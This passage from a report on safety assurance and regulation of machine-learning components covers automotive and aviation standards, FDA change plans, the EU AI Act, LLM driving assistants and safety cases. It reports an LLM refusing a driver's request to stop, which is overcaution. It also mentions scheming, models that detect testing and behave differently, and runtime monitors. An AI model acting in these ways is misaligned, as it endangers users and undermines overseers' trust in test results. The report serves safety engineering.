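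UL 4600 starts from the whole product. It requires an independent assessment, the SPIs described earlier, and a safety case that covers operation and maintenance as well as design. It addresses machine learning and training data but doesn't prescribe a development method or a minimum accuracy. A manufacturer could use ISO/PAS 8800 for the detector and UL 4600 for the vehicle. The overgrown hedge is more likely to come up under UL 4600, because the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case how the vehicle stays safe as its surroundings change.

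In aviation, EASA calls its approach to development *learning assurance* and draws the process as a W instead of the usual V. Engineers verify the trained model, convert it for the aircraft's hardware and then verify it again. This covers the transfer premise, that the deployed component behaves as the tested model did. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect drift, misuse and falling performance after deployment.

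EASA wrote its first proposed AI regulations in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

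SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft with a narrower scope, covering only supervised models that stop learning before release. Engineers may use it only for functions up to design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. This excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security, on which EUROCAE plans separate reports.

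The draft treats a model and its data processing as a single "ML constituent", much as AMLAS distinguishes an ML component from its model. But according to the committee's presentation, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A stop-sign detector can be correct at release and unsuitable a year later because the signs have changed. An aviation company would need other rules and procedures for such changes.

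### Rules for medical devices and high-risk AI

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA to review a significant change to a medical device before selling the new version. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

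- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks

For example, the manufacturer of software that finds cancer on digital slides might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The manufacturer can't use the plan to give the product a new intended use.

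The tests need to compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one. If they only compare it with the previous version, and allow the share of cancers detected to drop by up to one percentage point each time, a product that starts at 97% could fall to 92% after five updates that all pass.

These plans describe retraining and verification in more detail than they describe what happens in an individual hospital. In the prostate project, each hospital had connected the software to its systems differently. Such a hospital would still have to check its own connections after an update, even if the regulator had approved the change years earlier.

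The EU AI Act addresses the users of a system more directly. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and control the quality of the data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
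| Test accuracy and robustness, and document the system | Follow the instructions for use |
| Explain the system's limits and known risks | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Design the system to keep logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Monitor its use, report risks and incidents, and suspend use if necessary |

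The Act gives the provider a longer and more technical list of duties than the deployer. The provider has to tell the deployer about known risks, and the deployer has to report serious incidents to the provider. Several entries in the handover table would therefore become legal duties.

The Act has no separate category for an integrator. A company that builds a high-risk system around somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of that system. It must have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access it needs, except for some free and open-source components. A deployer can also become a provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or giving another system a new, high-risk purpose.

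These duties wouldn't apply directly to the three companies behind the stop-sign detector, because the Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the separate laws for those industries. That is why EASA is writing its own rules.

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026 to changes in the AI rules that postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

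### General-purpose models in safety-related roles

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model (LLM), is one trained without a particular final system in mind. Its developer may have millions of customers and know little about what each one does with the model. The customers usually can't inspect the training data or influence the training. AMLAS relies on the ability to do both, and Paterson and colleagues wrote it mainly for conventional models.

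*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, York and Jaguar Land Rover, 2026) examines LLMs that turn a driver's spoken requests into driving commands. It distinguishes *upstream* problems, which arise in the general-purpose model, from *downstream* problems, which arise in the vehicle. The manufacturer has to assure the whole system but controls only the downstream part.

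The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, and an LLM then chooses a script for the vehicle to run. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four versions, which differed only in the LLM. They ran the tests on a laptop, not in a moving car.

The fastest version took 1.8 seconds on average, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. The slowest response took 105 seconds, in which time the same vehicle would travel nearly 1.5 kilometres. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these times may not apply to newer ones.

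Two errors illustrate the problem of ownership. When the driver said "Stop here please", one model refused to help. Its developer had presumably trained it to refuse some requests without considering that a refusal could leave a car moving. In the other case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recogniser returned an empty transcript and the LLM chose a lane change to the left. Only the company that combined the recogniser and the LLM could have added a rule to ignore empty transcripts.

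The test was too small to estimate how often such errors occur. The LLMs chose the same script as a simple keyword rule for 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure correctness, since the keyword rule itself chose a change to the left lane for "Please speed up".

Current standards offer limited help. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections in ISO/PAS 8800 on value alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as people want and expect. One suggested measure is to specify the desired values, which for an LLM often means writing instructions in plain text. The researchers consider this untested in safety-critical settings.

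### How the BIG argument connects model and system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that includes both conventional and general-purpose models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is ethical and concerns whether the benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. A safety argument for each complete system, based on SACE, supports it. The arguments for the models are below that.

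The argument for a model trained for one purpose is based on AMLAS, while the argument for a general-purpose model is about its capabilities. For each capability that could lead to unacceptable outcomes, the developer argues either that the model can't cause them or that controls reduce the risk. When a company adapts a general-purpose model to a specific task, the safety case links the two model arguments.

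Suppose a manufacturer adapts a general-purpose model to recognise the hand-held stop boards used at roadworks. The system argument would cover how early the vehicle has to recognise a board and what happens if it doesn't. The purpose-specific argument would cover the manufacturer's images of boards and its test results. The general-purpose argument might cover whether the original model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it can, good test results may not carry over to the road, however carefully the manufacturer chose its images.

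An example from intensive care shows how the levels can influence each other. Sudden changes in vasopressor dose can harm a patient. In 2,160 cases, a model for treating sepsis recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians. Its developers added a penalty for large changes and gave the model information about them, and the share fell to 8%. They could do this because they controlled the training. A hospital using somebody else's general-purpose model might only be able to block large changes or ask a doctor to confirm them.

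The BIG argument shows where evidence about a general-purpose model belongs, but gives little guidance on what the model's developer should hand over. Habli and colleagues describe safety arguments for such models as at an early stage and not yet independently scrutinised.

### Safety cases that a customer can use

Barrett and colleagues make a more specific proposal about the handover. They imagined a robot manufacturer that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the underlying model, arguing that it wasn't capable of causing severe harm through scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims. The team tried to use this as the safety case for a bought-in component and found three obstacles:

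- The safety case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. A customer buys the model, not the oversight.
- It addressed only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. The robot company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.
- The developers and outside reviewers had raised objections that remained unresolved.

A safety claim about billion-dollar harms doesn't help a company that a $50 million accident could ruin. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers supply safety cases written for customers. These would state the conditions of use and the customer's obligations, describe how the model can fail, and provide evaluation results for an identified configuration. Customers could use the results to decide what safeguards their own system needs.

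*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also calls for a definition of the complete system, including the tools the model can use, and for limits on when the safety case remains valid, based on the model's version, where it is used and what it can do. This matters when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may be able to replace the model without any change to the customer's product.

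The trial involved no real company and used no operational evidence. Four people played the roles of experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. The trial showed that one published safety case was a poor fit for one imagined customer. The recommendation is based mainly on what suppliers already do in other industries.

European rules for the most capable general-purpose models don't settle whether the provider or the car manufacturer has to show that the model recognises a stop board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a provider to assign four responsibilities within its own organisation: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance.

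### Can deployment evidence replace development evidence?

A company that buys a general-purpose model will usually lack much of the development evidence. Its safety case then depends partly on whether tests, monitors and experience in use can make up for the missing evidence.

*Taming Silent Failures* argues that a monitor can detect when an AI component fails without warning and put the vehicle into a safe state. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between a complex component and a simpler safety mechanism, such as this monitor. They can then concentrate their proof on the monitor, which is much simpler than a neural network.

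Habli and colleagues accept a more limited version of this. Their example is a monitor that prevents an AI component from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to a drone's propellers. The monitor lowers the component's contribution to the risk of collision, so the argument for the model may not need to be as demanding.

Experience in use can also count as evidence. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists "proven in use" as one route for ML components under existing standards. For its most critical functions, ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about 33 years to reach that total. A developer that retrains its model every few months could never collect that much evidence about one version.

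EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is a strong form of compensation, but it works only when the correct answer is available and there is time to check the output against it.

The objection to compensation starts from EASA's point that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from its data and learning process. A manufacturer that knows the training data contained no snow will test the model in snow. Without that knowledge, it has to guess where the model is weak. It also can't tell whether the developer trained the model on a public set of test images, so it needs private test images.

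Monitors don't remove this difficulty. A drone's monitor can check an output against a known safe range, but a monitor can't use such a range to tell that a detector has missed a stop sign. A monitor can also miss a kind of failure that its designers never specified, as happened with FAME.

Each side is right about a different claim. A manufacturer can measure how often a fixed version of any model misses stop signs without having the training data, provided it tests the model on enough new signs in the right mix of conditions. But the result gives little reason to trust the model on signs unlike those in the test, and a record of careful development would give at least some reason for that trust.

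How much this matters depends on the model's role. Suppose a general-purpose model can add stop signs to those the conventional detector reports but can't remove any. If it misses a sign, the vehicle is no worse off than with the detector alone, so the manufacturer mainly has to limit false reports. If the model would have caused no unnecessary stops in 3,000 km of representative shadow operation, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it would cause fewer than one per 1,000 km, assuming such stops occur independently.

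If the same model replaced the conventional detector, any gap in its training could lead to a missed sign. The manufacturer would then need much stronger evidence, and shadow operation would be unlikely to reveal the rarest gaps. The same problem would arise more gradually if the manufacturer kept the conventional detector but relaxed the detector's requirements because the new model supplemented it.
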